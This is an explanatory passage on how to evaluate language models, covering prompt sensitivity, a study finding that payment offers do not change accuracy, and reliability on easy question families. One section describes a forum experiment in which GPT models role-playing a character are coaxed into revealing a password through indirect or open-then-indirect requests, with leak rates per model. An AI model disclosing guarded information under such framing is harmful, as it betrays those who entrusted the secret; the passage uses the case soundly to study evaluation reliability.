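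Offers of payment don't appear to affect newer models' accuracy. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text. Some prompts promised $0.50 per correct answer, some ruled out payment, and some told the model that it was a human participant. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6% in all five conditions. With 3,680 answers per condition, the study would probably have detected an average effect of more than about 2 percentage points. Some of the published p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but the averages don't depend on them.

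Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model exerts maximum effort whatever the prompt contains. This claim is too strong, because a request to reason step by step can change how much computation a model uses. Their experiment shows only that these particular promises did not change it.

### Best, average or worst prompt?

Which score to report depends on what the reader needs to know:

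- The best prompt, measured on held-out items, suits questions about what a model can be made to do, including dangerous abilities. It also suits a company that will run one tuned prompt.
- The average over a fixed set of reasonable prompts suits comparisons between models, and users who write their own requests.
- The worst prompt suits promises that have to hold however someone phrases the request. Choosing it also requires fresh items or runs, because the lowest of 20 scores is partly bad luck.

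A small experiment posted on an internet forum shows that a single prompt can badly mislead an evaluator who wants such a promise. The experimenters had GPT models play a character who learns a password and must not reveal it. In the indirect version, a second character asks the first to repeat word for word what it was told. In the other version, the second character asks openly for the password, is refused, and then makes the indirect request. They ran each version 30 times per model. The table shows how often each model kept the secret.

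| Characters' names | Request | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Indirect | 50% | 100% |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Open, then indirect | 10% | 63% |
| Jane, Mark, Luke | Indirect | 0% | 100% |
| Jane, Mark, Luke | Open, then indirect | 73% | 33% |

An evaluator who used only the indirect version would conclude that GPT-4 never gives the password away. With the other version and the second set of names, GPT-4 reveals it two thirds of the time and looks less reliable than GPT-3.5. With thirty runs, the margin of error is at most about 18 points, which is too small to explain these gaps. When the experimenters replaced the open request with a harmless question about the time, GPT-4 kept the secret every time and GPT-3.5 kept it 80% of the time. They suggested that an ordinary question makes the conversation look less like a story about someone being tricked, but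 they had no explanation for the effect of the names.

A single score doesn't show how it was obtained, so evaluators should also report how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, which items they held out, how much reasoning the model could do, and how the scorer treated unreadable answers. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which optimizes a prompt for one situation, from prompt science, which makes claims that others can test. For example, a score of 82% for one prompt is an engineering result, while the claim that adding a definition raises F1 on unfamiliar categories can be tested with new prompts and documents.

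### Being right every time

Afridi and colleagues list prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persist from GPT-3 to GPT-5. The newest models still show some prompt sensitivity, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four. Those in the same family use the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout.

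The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Sixteen correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would meet it for only 61% of the families. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% on all four of four tries, so it mostly failed the same questions each time.

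Among the 12 best models, most question families with any mistakes had only one question that caused them. Sensitivity to phrasing may explain part of this, but different models often failed the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Some variants are probably harder, for example because an image has overlapping objects, so the drop from about 97% to 86% combines wording, difficulty and chance. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so everyday questions should cause fewer failures.

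At the other extreme, Kelly and colleagues counted a family as solved if any of the 16 answers was correct. The five best models scored 100% by that measure, and Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. The measure is too lenient to show this, because a model that always failed one question in every family would also score 100%.

The results are more encouraging for extraction from text than they are overall, because 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. On mathematics and symbol manipulation, also without images, Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort from high to low and kept the questions the same.
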